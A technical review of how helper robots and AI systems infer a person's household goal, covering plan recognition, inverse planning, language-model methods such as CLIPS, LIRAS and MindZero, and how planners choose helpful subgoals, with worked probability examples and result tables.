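Baker and colleagues worked out the best route from every square of a small grid. The same approach is impossible in a household, where objects can be arranged in thousands of ways. For a long time the usual alternative was a *plan library*, a list of the ways to carry out each goal. *CASPER* (Vinanzi and Cangelosi, 2022) still uses one for a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot infers a person's actions from whether they are near an object, moving towards it or holding something, then matches those actions to a plan in the library. Someone has to write these plans in advance, so a person who makes breakfast in an unlisted way may confuse the robot.

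*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a description of what each action requires and changes, plus a set of possible goals. The method keeps a goal only if some optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in the observed order. To test this, it compares the best plan for the goal with the best plan that also includes those actions, and keeps the goal if the two are equally good. In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", and has made three moves. "Tray" takes 14 moves whether or not the plan has to include those three. The other two words can also be spelled in 14 moves, but not by a plan that includes those three, so the method rejects them.

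This is too strict for people, who rarely do anything in the cheapest possible way. If a person takes a path that isn't the shortest route to any goal, the method rejects every goal. A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, fixed this by ranking the goals instead. For each goal *G*, a planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions *O* and the cost of the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between the two costs gives the odds:

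$$\frac{P(O \mid G)}{P(\text{not } O \mid G)} = \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,c(G, O) - c(G, \text{not } O)\,]\big)$$

This is the rule behind the fork example. Looking only at whether an action fits a goal would lose information, as another of their examples shows. A person on a grid can move only up, down, left or right. One goal is straight above them, one is up and to the left, and one is up and to the right. Their first move is up, which begins a shortest route to each of the three goals. However, someone heading for either of the side goals could just as well have started sideways, so the goal straight above is now the most likely. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) makes the general point that an action is informative only relative to what the person could have done but didn't.

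Ramírez and Geffner's method can also work when the helper missed some of the person's actions, for example because it was in another room. They tested this on a kitchen problem in which the person is making breakfast, lunch or dinner and only some actions are visible, such as taking food or using an appliance. When the method had 10% of the plan's actions, or about one action, it ranked the true goal first or tied for first 88% of the time. With half or more of the actions, it always did. Because of ties, the method ranked an average of between 1.2 and 1.5 of the three goals first.

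An exact planner took between one and eight minutes to solve each of these kitchen problems. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took less than two seconds and ranked the true goal first just as often. In a block-stacking problem with 20 possible words and half of the actions visible, however, the faster planner ranked the true word first or tied for first only 54% of the time, while the exact planner always did.

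### People who plan badly

A common objection to inverse planning is that people are not rational enough for it to work. The formula with β allows for people occasionally failing to choose the best option, but it assumes they know the cost of every option. People often don't look far enough ahead to know those costs.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, answer the objection by modelling how a person plans. Their simulated person searches for a plan until reaching a randomly chosen limit, carries out the partial plan found so far, and then searches again. The person can therefore follow a promising route and discover too late that it is a dead end.

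The inference algorithm SIPS keeps a collection of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the person acts, SIPS extends a plan only when it runs out, so it never has to solve the whole task for every goal in advance. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted what happened, and when too few hold most of the weight, it replaces low-weight hypotheses with copies of higher-weight ones. This method of weighting and replacing hypotheses is called a *particle filter*.

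Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a standard method that tries to work out the best action for every state and goal beforehand. In Doors, Keys and Gems, with three quarters of each episode observed, SIPS ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases. The standard method did so in 33%, the chance level for three gems, because its calculations had not converged. SIPS averaged less than a second per step, and the standard method about two and a half minutes. In a taxi problem with only 125 states, the standard method could finish its calculations and was right 92% of the time, compared with 67% for SIPS.

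Many of the episodes in that comparison came from the model of limited planning that SIPS assumes, which favours SIPS. Its results on episodes recorded from five people are more informative. SIPS ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in a word puzzle with five possible answers.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to three kinds of mistake: a muddled goal, a short-sighted plan and a slip in carrying out an action. In one of its puzzles, a player wants a red gem behind two doors, and each key works only once. The player uses a key on the first door without collecting the others, and so can never open the second. Human observers realised that the player wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The standard model with β instead lowered the probability of the red gem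 at that point, because the player could no longer reach it, and raised the probability of a yellow gem that needed no key. A helper using the standard model would therefore stop pursuing the right goal just when the person most needed help.

Across 16 such episodes, the limited-planning model's inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's. But models with noise only in the actions did slightly better in the episodes where the player only took a few wrong steps. Modelling mistakes also means deciding which mistakes are likely. Alanqary and colleagues assumed that players judge distances as if the doors weren't there, which suits a maze with locked doors but does little to explain how a tired person loses track of what they're doing while making dinner.

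A sensible person can also look irrational because of a false belief. Someone who opens an empty cabinet may have thought the plates were in there. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles this by using the same formula with β but computing the costs from the state the person believes they are in. Opening the cabinet is then evidence about both what the person wants and where they think it is. This makes inference harder, because the helper has to consider combinations of goals and beliefs.

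### NOPA: propose goals, then check them

Inverse planning also gets slower as the number of goals grows. With the 661 goals in Online Watch-And-Help, Ramírez and Geffner's method would have to solve 1,322 planning problems every time it updated its belief. NOPA avoids this by using a trained network to suggest a few goals and inverse planning to check them:

1. The network proposes 20 goals, each a full set of goal predicates. The same goal can appear more than once.
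2. For each proposal, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. Whenever the person acts, NOPA looks for that action in each predicted plan and discards the proposals whose plans don't contain it.
4. When no proposals are left, or the 15 steps are over, the network proposes 20 more.

The helper sets each goal's probability to its share of the remaining proposals. Suppose eight of the 20 proposals are for the kitchen table, eight for the coffee table and four for snacks. The person takes a fork, which none of the predicted plans for snacks include, so the helper discards those four proposals and each table has a probability of 0.5. If the person then walks to the kitchen table, and none of the coffee-table plans include that walk, only the kitchen-table proposals are left and the kitchen table's probability rises to 1. With β = 1, the same two actions gave 0.82.

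In an example from Puig and colleagues, a simulated person is setting the kitchen table for three. At step 2 the person is walking towards the dishwasher, so NOPA drops proposals about apples and salmon, which are elsewhere. At step 8 the person takes a fork, so NOPA infers that they are setting a table for at least one, and the helper goes to get a plate. At step 10 the person heads for the kitchen table, which makes the location clear, but the number of place settings becomes clear only later.

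The network receives only the first and current states, although the whole history is available. This is because the simulated person worked alone in the training episodes, so a plate reached the table only after the person had fetched it. A helper can bring plates while the person is still at the cutlery drawer, and a network trained on whole sequences would have had no such sequence in its training data. The difference between the first and current states depends less on who moved what, and in which order.

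That solution has a weakness, because the current state includes the helper's own work. If the helper wrongly puts two plates on the coffee table, the network's input shows them arriving there just as if the person had moved them, so the network may propose the coffee table more often. Step 3 limits this error because it uses only the person's actions. But the network receives no record of the proposals that NOPA has discarded, so it can propose a wrong goal again in the next batch.

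The inverse planning and the network's proposals both improve the inference. When Puig and colleagues removed the inverse planning, the helper took longer to infer the goal accurately and saved the person significantly less time. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones also made the inference much worse. In most of the tests, however, the same planner predicted the person's actions and controlled the simulated person, so the helper's model of the person was unusually accurate. A study with ten real people found no significant drop in performance.

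Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, use a similar combination but adjust the weight of each proposal gradually instead of keeping or discarding it. The task is to guess which English word someone is spelling with a tower of lettered blocks. If the blocks so far read "ink", a model of common letter sequences might propose "pink". If the person then puts a "t" on top of the "p" block, they would have to remove the "t" to spell "pink", so inverse planning gives that word a much lower probability.

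This method was about as accurate as checking all 145 to 807 possible words, and took far less computation. It also matched the guesses of 100 human participants better than checking every word did, partly because it stuck with misleading early guesses, as people do. That makes it a better account of human reasoning, but a helper would do better without this tendency.

### What each method needs

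| Method | Labelled examples | Model of what actions do | Possible goals | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch-And-Help recogniser | Thousands | None | Any combination of 30 predicates | Acts like the person in the training data |
| Inverse planning | None | Required | A list, checked one by one | Acts fairly efficiently |
| NOPA | Hundreds or thousands | Required | Whatever the network can propose | Acts as the planner predicts |

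The recogniser runs fastest but handles new situations worst. In an unfamiliar apartment, inverse planning can still infer that the forks are on the way to one table and not the other, as long as its model of the apartment is right. NOPA needs both labels and a world model, but it can tolerate mistakes in either part better than a helper that has only that part. However, if the network never proposes the true goal, checking its proposals won't find it.

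*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) criticises goal inference methods for needing the full set of possible goals and past actions labelled with their true goals. Only the two methods that train a network need the labels, but inverse planning still needs someone to supply the possible goals. The paper also objects that these methods ignore habits. If a robot starts by treating every goal as equally likely, it can't use the time of day to predict that someone will want coffee at eight in the morning.

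That objection is right about the usual experiments, but Bayes' rule works with any starting probabilities. Suppose the person in the kitchen gathers snacks on eight evenings out of ten and sets each of the two tables on one of the others. After they take a fork, the probability that they are gathering snacks is 0.35, and the probability for each table is 0.32. When the goals started out equally likely, the probability of snacks was 0.06. With the goals this close, the helper would do well to keep watching. To use habits this way, it would need a record of what this person usually does, which brings back some of the need for data that inverse planning had removed.

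*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* points out that standard tests of inverse planning also leave out social context, even for actions like fetching food that people often do with others. Someone who sees the helper going for the plates may stop and wait. A model of that person that assumes they are working alone would treat the wait as a pointless delay, or as evidence that they never wanted plates.

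Actions can also leave part of a goal unclear. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier methods for relying on a fixed set of goals, or on actions or instructions alone. In the paper's example, a person adds pasta to boiling water. The dish could have a red or a white sauce, so the robot asks which they would like.

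## What do language and language models add to goal inference?

The cook in that example could have made the goal clear by saying "red sauce" at the start. People who want help usually say something, but often only as much as the situation requires. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", a helper that saw the plates can work out how many to bring and where to put them. Language models let a helper use ordinary speech like this as evidence of the goal. Researchers have since given them larger roles, such as proposing possible goals or inferring the goal directly.

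### Speech as part of a plan

CLIPS adds speech to inverse planning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume that a person who wants help has a plan for both parties in mind and says part of it aloud. Their model of the person has four steps:

1. The person has a goal, such as reaching the yellow gem in a puzzle with keys and locked doors.
2. They work out a joint plan, which covers the helper's actions as well as their own. As in the formula with β, they usually choose efficient actions but not always.
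3. If they decide to speak, they pick a few important actions from the next part of the plan. These form a command in a formal notation, for example that the helper should hand over key 2, which is blue.
4. They put the command into everyday words, such as "Hand me the blue key."

CLIPS uses a language model only for the last step. Given a command and some examples of commands paired with sentences, the language model supplies the probability of the sentence that the person used. The helper hears the sentence but never sees the command, so CLIPS adds up the probabilities over every command that could lie behind it:

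$$P(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{c} P(u \mid c)\; P(c \mid s, \pi)$$

Here *u* is what the person said, π is the joint plan, *c* is a command and *s* is the current state. The request "Can you pass me the red key?" is very unlikely under a plan in which the helper never touches a red key, so hearing it is evidence against that plan and its goal.

The joint plan also keeps the calculation manageable. The model's assumption is that the person expects a sensible partner, so the helper doesn't have to reason about what the person expects it to think they want. This suits someone who has thought the task through, but works less well for someone who asks for a key first and works out afterwards what to do with it.

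### How words and actions settle an ambiguous request

In one of CLIPS's puzzles, the person asks for a red key when there are three. To see how the helper can tell which one they mean, suppose that the person's steps so far suit the yellow and blue gems equally well, and that a red key is useful for reaching the yellow or the red gem. The four gems start out equally likely, and the probabilities in the first two columns are invented:

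| Gem | Chance of these steps | Chance of these words | Belief from steps only | Belief from words only | Belief from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Blue | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | <0.01 |

The person's steps and words each fit two possible goals, but only the yellow gem fits both. Of the three red keys the person could have meant, only one is sensible to use on the way to that gem, so CLIPS picks it up.

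The same reasoning can fill in an incomplete request. In another puzzle, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while a helper that took the request literally would bring only one.

### Why the helper's own actions are not evidence

The helper also acts while it is working out the goal, and it is tempting to include those actions in the update. An outside observer watching two people carry out a joint plan would be right to learn from both of them. With *g* for the goal and *u*<sub>t</sub> for what the person says at step *t*, including saying nothing, the observer's belief is:

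$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a^H_{t-1}, a^R_{t-1})\; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(a^H_t, a^R_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

The helper should use this instead:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{history}) \propto P(g,\pi) \prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a^H_{t-1}, a^R_{t-1})\; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(a^H_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

Only the last factor differs. The observer uses the probability of both parties' actions given the plan, while the helper uses only the probability of the person's actions.

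Suppose the helper stands still for three steps to watch. Under the joint plan, the probability that the helper stands still at each step is 0.1 if the person needs a key fetched and 0.9 if they can manage alone. A helper that used the observer's formula would multiply the odds that it isn't needed by nine at each step, or by 729 over the three steps. It would then have a reason to keep standing still, which would raise the odds further. The helper's formula leaves the odds unchanged, because the helper stood still out of uncertainty about the goal and not because of the person's plan.

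The helper's actions still appear in the factor for the state, so if the helper moves a plate, the formula doesn't count the plate's new position as evidence of what the person wants. NOPA's network can't make this distinction because its input shows only that the plate has moved.

In the mathematics of causation, this distinction is usually called *do*. The helper *did* the action, so the action isn't evidence about what came before it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses the term "self-delusion" for the mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence. In its example, a program chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. If the program treats its own choices as evidence, it tends to repeat them and often settles on the wrong option, but if it treats them as interventions, it explores more and finds the best one. The paper extends the point to language models, whose own words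 become part of the text they continue. A language model that has written "you're setting the coffee table" could therefore treat its own guess as evidence about the person.

### How well CLIPS works

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with four gems each and on 25 household problems, such as setting a table, with six to 12 possible goals each. They compared it with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with a helper that carried out the request literally without considering the goal. The plan lengths in this table are relative to CLIPS, so 1.26 means a plan 26% longer:

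| Helper | Probability of true goal, puzzles | Plan length, puzzles | Probability of true goal, household | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal request | – | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |

For the puzzles, the literal helper in the table is the version that carried out the request as efficiently as possible. Perfect scores were not possible because, in some problems, even an ideal observer could not tell which of several goals the person had.

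One hundred people also watched 15 of the puzzles each, chose the gems they thought likely, and said how the helper should assist. CLIPS's inferences correlated at 0.93 with their average answers. The typical participant's answers correlated at 0.85 with that average, so CLIPS came closer to the group's view than most of its members did. CLIPS was also better at choosing how to assist. Of the keys and doors it chose, 97% were right, compared with 83% of those the participants chose.

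Actions alone scored 0.31, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, but this result is little evidence of how informative actions usually are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the problems to vary how much the words and the actions revealed, and stopped each one at the moment of the request, before the person could show more. The simulated person also followed a joint plan of the kind that CLIPS assumes, unless the helper clearly wasn't following it. CLIPS checks every goal and plan in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say won't work when there are many more of them.

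### Leaving the inference to a language model

A simpler design is to give a language model the rules, the scene and the request, and ask it for the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried this with GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. It gave the true gem a probability of 0.29, and its inferences were almost uncorrelated with people's.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions*, found similar weaknesses in GPT-4 Turbo. In one of their examples, a person who has been putting books in a box says "Could you pass that from the sofa?" Their method, FISER, works out which object the person wants before choosing actions. On requests that a helper could resolve from the person's earlier actions, FISER raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 25% to 36%. The same separation raised the success rate of a small network trained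 from scratch for the task from 55% to 74%, and people scored 80%.

On the most ambiguous requests, a version of the network that also inferred the person's wider plan scored 51%, while people scored 30%. These requests don't contain enough information to identify the right object, so the network had probably learned which objects the task generator tends to pick. Learning a real person's regular habits would be useful, but the patterns here came from a program.

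Later models did much better. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 30 two-player puzzles of the same type as CLIPS's. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.81. That is about as high as the test can measure, since the average ratings of one half of the participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.73. GPT-4V's poor result is therefore no longer evidence that language models can't do this task.

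Ying and colleagues' own system, LIRAS, used a much weaker language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and reached a correlation of 0.78. The language model translates the rules of the game into a formal description of what each action requires and changes, lists the player's possible goals, and converts the pictures into symbols. This removes much of the manual work that inverse planning usually needs. Inverse planning then infers the goal. When Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred the goal from the formal description instead, the correlation fell to 0.53.

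LIRAS also matched people's judgments more consistently than the language model o3 when the rules changed. In one puzzle, a player walks past some nearby blue keys towards a blue key in the top right corner. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have taken a nearer key. If keys can be reused, the corner key opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B are about equally likely. People and LIRAS judged both cases this way, but o3 rated A and B similarly likely when each key worked only once and favoured B when keys could be reused. Across all the puzzles with reusable keys, LIRAS's judgments had a correlation of 0.75 with people's, compared with 0.52 for o3. However, o3's correlation was slightly higher than LIRAS's in a variant where keys open doors of a different colour.

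To use LIRAS, Ying and colleagues had to spell out the available actions and regenerate the descriptions until one ran without errors. LIRAS also reads a scene one grid square at a time, which wouldn't work in a real kitchen. Its scores measure agreement with people, not whether the inferred goal was correct.

### When nobody has listed the goals

CLIPS needs a list of possible goals, but nobody can list everything a person might cook. In BALI, a cooking helper by Ghose and colleagues, a language model writes the list. Suppose a person says "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetches oats and fruit. The language model might propose fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, with a score for how well each fits what the person has said and done so far. It updates the list after each new action. BALI then searches a few steps ahead for actions that suit the dishes on the list and the person's stated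 preferences.

Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals, with an average recipe of about 23 steps, and counted every unnecessary step as a mistake by the helper. These are the results without any questions to the person:

| Helper | Mistakes per meal | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALI | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 87.3% |
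| Dialogue only | 13.44 | 56.7% | 89.8% |

BALI made far fewer mistakes than the dialogue-only helper, even though it ranked the right dish first only slightly more often. Better goal inference can't explain the whole difference, because the dialogue-only helper acted only on the dish it ranked first, didn't look ahead and ignored what the person had already done. Part of BALI's advantage probably comes from considering several dishes when it chooses an action.

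Language also helps less when the helper has a list of possible goals. When every helper had the full list of 30 recipes, BALI made 1.92 mistakes per meal, while a helper that used actions but no language, along with stored ways of cooking each dish, made 2.12.

A language model can also replace the planner in inverse planning. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person who sees the target from a different side. For each target the person might have in mind, a language model predicts what they would do, then compares the prediction with what they did and said. The robot's planner and the part that handles conversation both receive the resulting probabilities. Nobody has to specify a penalty for each action, but the inference is only as good as the language model's predictions of what people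 do.

### MindZero: learning to infer goals without labels

Running predictions like these at every step is slow. With MindZero, Zhang and colleagues do the slow part during training, so that a small language model can afterwards infer goals in one pass. The model reads what the person has done so far and outputs several possible goals, each with a probability. Nobody tells it the true goal during training. It earns a higher reward when its goals explain the person's actions well:

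$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \big[\log P(\text{actions} \mid g_i) + \log P(g_i)\big] \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

The model outputs the goals *g*<sub>i</sub> and their probabilities *q*<sub>i</sub>. Each part of the formula discourages a different kind of bad answer:

- *P*(actions | *g*<sub>i</sub>) is the chance that a person with this goal would have acted as they did. If the person has just taken two forks, "set the table for two" scores well and "put the shopping in the fridge" scores badly.
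- *P*(*g*<sub>i</sub>) is the *prior*, or how plausible the goal was before the person did anything. Without it, the model could propose putting every object in the apartment on the kitchen table. Whatever the person picked up would fit that goal, but hardly anyone would want it, so its prior is very low.
- The last sum, including its minus sign, is the *entropy* of the probabilities. It is zero when one goal has all the probability and largest when all the goals have equal shares, so it rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open.

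To see why the entropy matters, suppose the model names two goals. For the kitchen table, the chance of the actions times the prior is 0.3, and for the coffee table it is 0.1. Bayes' rule then gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Here are the rewards for three possible answers, using natural logarithms:

| Kitchen table, coffee table | Reward without entropy | Reward with entropy |
|---|---|---|
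| 1, 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | −1.48 | −0.92 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −1.75 | −1.06 |

Without the entropy, the model would do best to be certain of the likelier goal, however weak the evidence. Including the entropy makes the answer from Bayes' rule the best one for any set of goals. The highest possible reward is then the logarithm of the goals' combined score, here log 0.4, so the model also gains by naming the goals that best explain the actions. The goals must differ, since a model that listed the kitchen table twice would be rewarded for it twice. Zhang and colleagues ask for diverse goals in their household prompt.

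MindZero still needs estimates of how likely the actions are given a goal and how likely the goal is in the first place. In the grid game Construction, a planner computes the probability of the actions, and every goal has the same prior. Each goal there names exactly two blocks, so the model can't simply name every object. In the household tasks, the large language model Qwen3-235B-A22B estimates both probabilities. These estimates take the place of labels, so if they contain errors about what people want, the small model will learn those errors. However, MindZero needs little data. The household training used only 20 episodes, which gave 968 moments at which to infer a goal.

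### What MindZero's experiments show

In the household tests, Zhang and colleagues changed only the model that inferred the goals. NOPA's planner chose the helper's actions every time, so differences in speedup come from the inference:

| Model inferring the goal | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| None (random goal) | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 12.3% |
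| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero (Qwen3-4B after training) | 19.1% |

The trained model did better than the much larger model that judged its answers during training, probably because judging whether a goal fits is easier than thinking of the right one. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, improved from 1.7% to 17.4%, but Llama-3.2-3B reached only 4.3%. Llama-3.2-3B couldn't write its answers in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on guesses from another model that hadn't been trained for the task. They think it learned to make similarly poor guesses while learning the format.

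The test had only 16 episodes, each run three times, so the lead of 1.4 percentage points over Gemini 3 Flash means little. The gain from 2.3% to 19.1% is much stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues say they trained and tested in different apartments, but one of the two test apartments is also on their training list. The large models ran without extended reasoning, because a helper has to decide quickly.

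Removing parts of MindZero lowered the speedup by very different amounts:

| Version | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Full MindZero | 19.1% |
| Without the prior | 17.0% |
| With one goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 5.2% |

The entropy bonus matters most, which fits the calculation above. If the model becomes certain too early, the planner pursues the wrong objects, and the planner can hedge only if it has more than one goal to consider. Zhang and colleagues say the prior is key to producing plausible goals, but a difference of 2.1 points over 16 episodes is weak evidence for that.

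Stable guesses about the goal mattered even more in Construction. MindZero produced speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two different base models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced none. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up a block before the task ended. A helper can fail in this way even if many of its individual guesses are reasonable.

The comparison was uneven, though, because only MindZero's prompt included the fact that the person always fetches the nearer of the two blocks first, and an instruction to list the blocks in that order. Some of MindZero's advantage may come from this hint, and a simple rule against changing course with every new guess might have helped the large models. Newer models may also make steadier guesses.

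The study with 12 people supports the main household result. Average time savings were 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not a significant difference. MindZero sped up all four tasks, while the untrained version of the same model saved an average of 2.6% and slowed people down on two tasks. Whether MindZero or Gemini 3 Flash saved more time depended on the task. Gemini 3 Flash saved 21.6% on one task, compared with 7.6% for MindZero, while MindZero saved 15.5% on another, compared with 7.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

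Slower methods can still be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also tested models on questions about what a person in an apartment wants and believes. AutoToM, which has a language model propose and check explanations each time it answers, got 80.2% right with Gemini 3 Flash, while MindZero's best score was 77.8%. They didn't try AutoToM as a helper because it was too slow. MindZero is nearly as accurate and fast enough to be useful while the person is still working.

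### Keeping track of what the person knows

Language models also infer wrong goals because they answer from everything in the text, including things the person never saw. If someone opens an empty cabinet because they think the plates are still there, the model may infer that they want something other than the plates.

*UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) reduces this error with a program that records, step by step, what each person could see or hear, what they therefore believe, and what they would do given their goal. The language model translates the story into this record and helps check the answer against it. Over five sets of questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6% when it answered directly and 95.6% with UserHarness. Claude Opus had the best result, 95.9%, and even an 8-billion-parameter model scored above 92%. Accuracy fell when the language models were allowed to overrule the record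 freely, because many of the answers they rejected had been right.

These high scores are partly due to the tests. A version of UserHarness with hand-written rules and no language model averaged 75.6%, ahead of GPT-5.4 on its own. On the household questions that Zhang and colleagues used, the rules alone scored 91.3%, well above MindZero and AutoToM. Qian and colleagues had refined the rules on the test questions, though without seeing the answers. They warn that such tests may overstate how well language models understand people. On another set of questions, the rules alone scored 6.8%, and adding a language model raised this to 95.4%.

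None of these questions requires the model to help anyone. *DialToM* (2026) compares how well models infer a speaker's state of mind from a conversation with how well they use it to forecast what happens next. All 14 models were significantly worse at forecasting, in each of three kinds of conversation. Among the models that did well, Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest gap. A helper also needs the forecast, because it has to fetch the plates before the person does.

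Small models that could run on a robot may also miss goals that people state. *Talk to Act* (2026) tested five of them on artificial conversations between a person and a robot, without training them for the task. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 4, identified the person's goal 63.6% of the time. MindZero's results suggest that training could raise that figure considerably, but its small models learned from actions rather than conversations.

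## How does a planner decide how to help?

Once the helper has a belief about the goal, it must choose its actions one step at a time while the person is also moving things around. In VirtualHome-Social, a player has an average of 167 possible actions at each step, which allows about 130 billion sequences of five actions, and fetching one plate can take more than five. The household planners therefore choose a subgoal first and then work out the actions to reach it.

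### From one goal to one action

Puig and colleagues built a *hierarchical planner* for Watch-And-Help, which works at two levels. It goes through the same cycle at every step:

1. It updates a belief about where objects are. The helper knows which objects exist, but at first it treats every possible location of an unseen object as equally likely. Opening an empty cabinet rules that cabinet out.
2. It samples one complete arrangement of the apartment from this belief.
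3. MCTS searches for a good order in which to achieve the remaining subgoals in that arrangement. Each subgoal names particular objects, such as plate 12 on table 31, although the goal would accept any plate.
4. A *regression planner* takes the first subgoal and works backwards from it until it reaches an action that the helper can take now.
5. The helper takes that action, and the cycle starts again.

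The fourth stage works backwards from the subgoal. Suppose the subgoal is a plate on the table. The last action must be putting the plate down, which requires the helper to be at the table holding the plate. To get the plate, the helper must grab it, which requires being next to an open cabinet. If the helper is across the room, it must first walk to the cabinet, so it takes that action. Working backwards saves time because the search excludes actions that don't lead to the subgoal, such as opening the fridge.

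The whole cycle takes 0.05 seconds on average, so the helper can make a new plan at every step. If the person picks up plate 12, the next plan uses another plate. Replanning also corrects wrong guesses about where things are. The planner treats the sampled arrangement as true, so the helper may walk to a cabinet, find no plates there, and then sample a new location for them. The helper keeps its guess about each object until an observation contradicts it, because guessing again at every step might make it turn around halfway to each cabinet.

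The simulated person uses the same planner as the helper, but with separate observations and a separate belief. Because they share a planner and a goal, both could easily go for the same plate. To avoid this, a helper that is given the true goal uses the person's plan to identify the subgoal they will pursue next, and removes that subgoal from its own options. If the person is on the way to one plate, the helper fetches the other plate or the forks.

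This planner doesn't plan the helper's path through a room in detail, so the helper sometimes blocks the person's way. More seriously, it accepts only one goal and treats it as certain. When Puig and colleagues gave the helper a random goal, its actions conflicted with the person's in 40% of episodes. A goal inferred from evidence will be wrong less often, but the planner can't account for the possibility that the plates might belong on either of two tables.

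### Scoring a subgoal when the goal is uncertain

NOPA's planner starts from the goals that its inference has not yet ruled out, each with a predicted plan for the person. It lists every condition that appears in any of these goals or at any point in the predicted plans. "The person is holding a plate" is not part of any goal, but it appears in the plans for setting either table, so handing over a plate becomes one of the helper's options. Puig and colleagues give each condition *e* a score:

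$$V(e) = p(e)\,\max\big(L_{\text{person}}(e) - L_{\text{helper}}(e),\,0\big) \;-\; L_{\text{helper}}(e) \;-\; 5\,\Delta D(e)$$

- *p*(*e*) is the probability that the person needs the condition, measured as the share of the remaining proposals that include it in their goal or predicted plan.
- *L*<sub>person</sub>(*e*) is the number of steps before the person would bring the condition about. If the predicted plans disagree, the planner uses the earliest.
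- *L*<sub>helper</sub>(*e*) is the number of steps the helper would need, according to its own MCTS plan.
- Δ*D*(*e*) is how much further the apartment would be from its original state.

The helper scores each condition by the expected number of steps saved, with penalties for the helper's work and for disturbing the home. It takes the first action towards the condition with the highest score and then scores all the conditions again.

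In the kitchen scene, after the person took a fork, inverse planning gave each table a probability of 0.47 and snacks 0.06. Suppose that handing over a plate takes the helper six steps and putting one on the kitchen table takes eight, and that either would save 14 steps if the person needs it. Leaving out the disturbance term, the scores are:

| Subgoal | Probability that the person needs it | Steps saved if needed | Helper's steps | Score |
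|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a plate | 0.94 | 14 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Put a plate on the kitchen table | 0.47 | 14 | 8 | −1.4 |
| The same, once the person has walked to that table | 0.82 | 14 | 8 | 3.5 |

The helper hands over the plate because the person needs it for either table. When the person walks to the kitchen table, placing the plate there directly becomes worthwhile, but the handover is still better, with a score of 7.2. With these step counts, the handover would win by 8 to 6 even if the helper were certain which table the person wanted, because it saves as many steps for less work. Direct placement wins when it saves the person more steps. If the person had other things to carry first, so that placing the plate saved 20 steps instead of 14, direct placement would score 1.4 at a probability of 0.47 and 8.4 at 0.82.

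The formula doesn't count the time a person may lose when the helper guesses wrong. If the helper puts the plate on the wrong table, the person may have to walk over and move it, but the formula gives the placement zero benefit rather than a negative value. The penalties for the helper's own steps and for disturbing the home do discourage such mistakes.

Another weakness is that NOPA's predicted plans cover only 15 steps, while a condition that appears only in a final goal counts as 100 steps away. The example above assumes longer predictions. With NOPA's actual settings, if no predicted plan puts a plate on the kitchen table within 15 steps, putting one there would score 0.47 × (100 − 8) − 8, or about 35, again without the disturbance term. A handover can score at most 15, because handovers come only from the predicted plans. The helper would then choose a table with roughly even odds of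 being right, which is the gamble the planner was designed to avoid.

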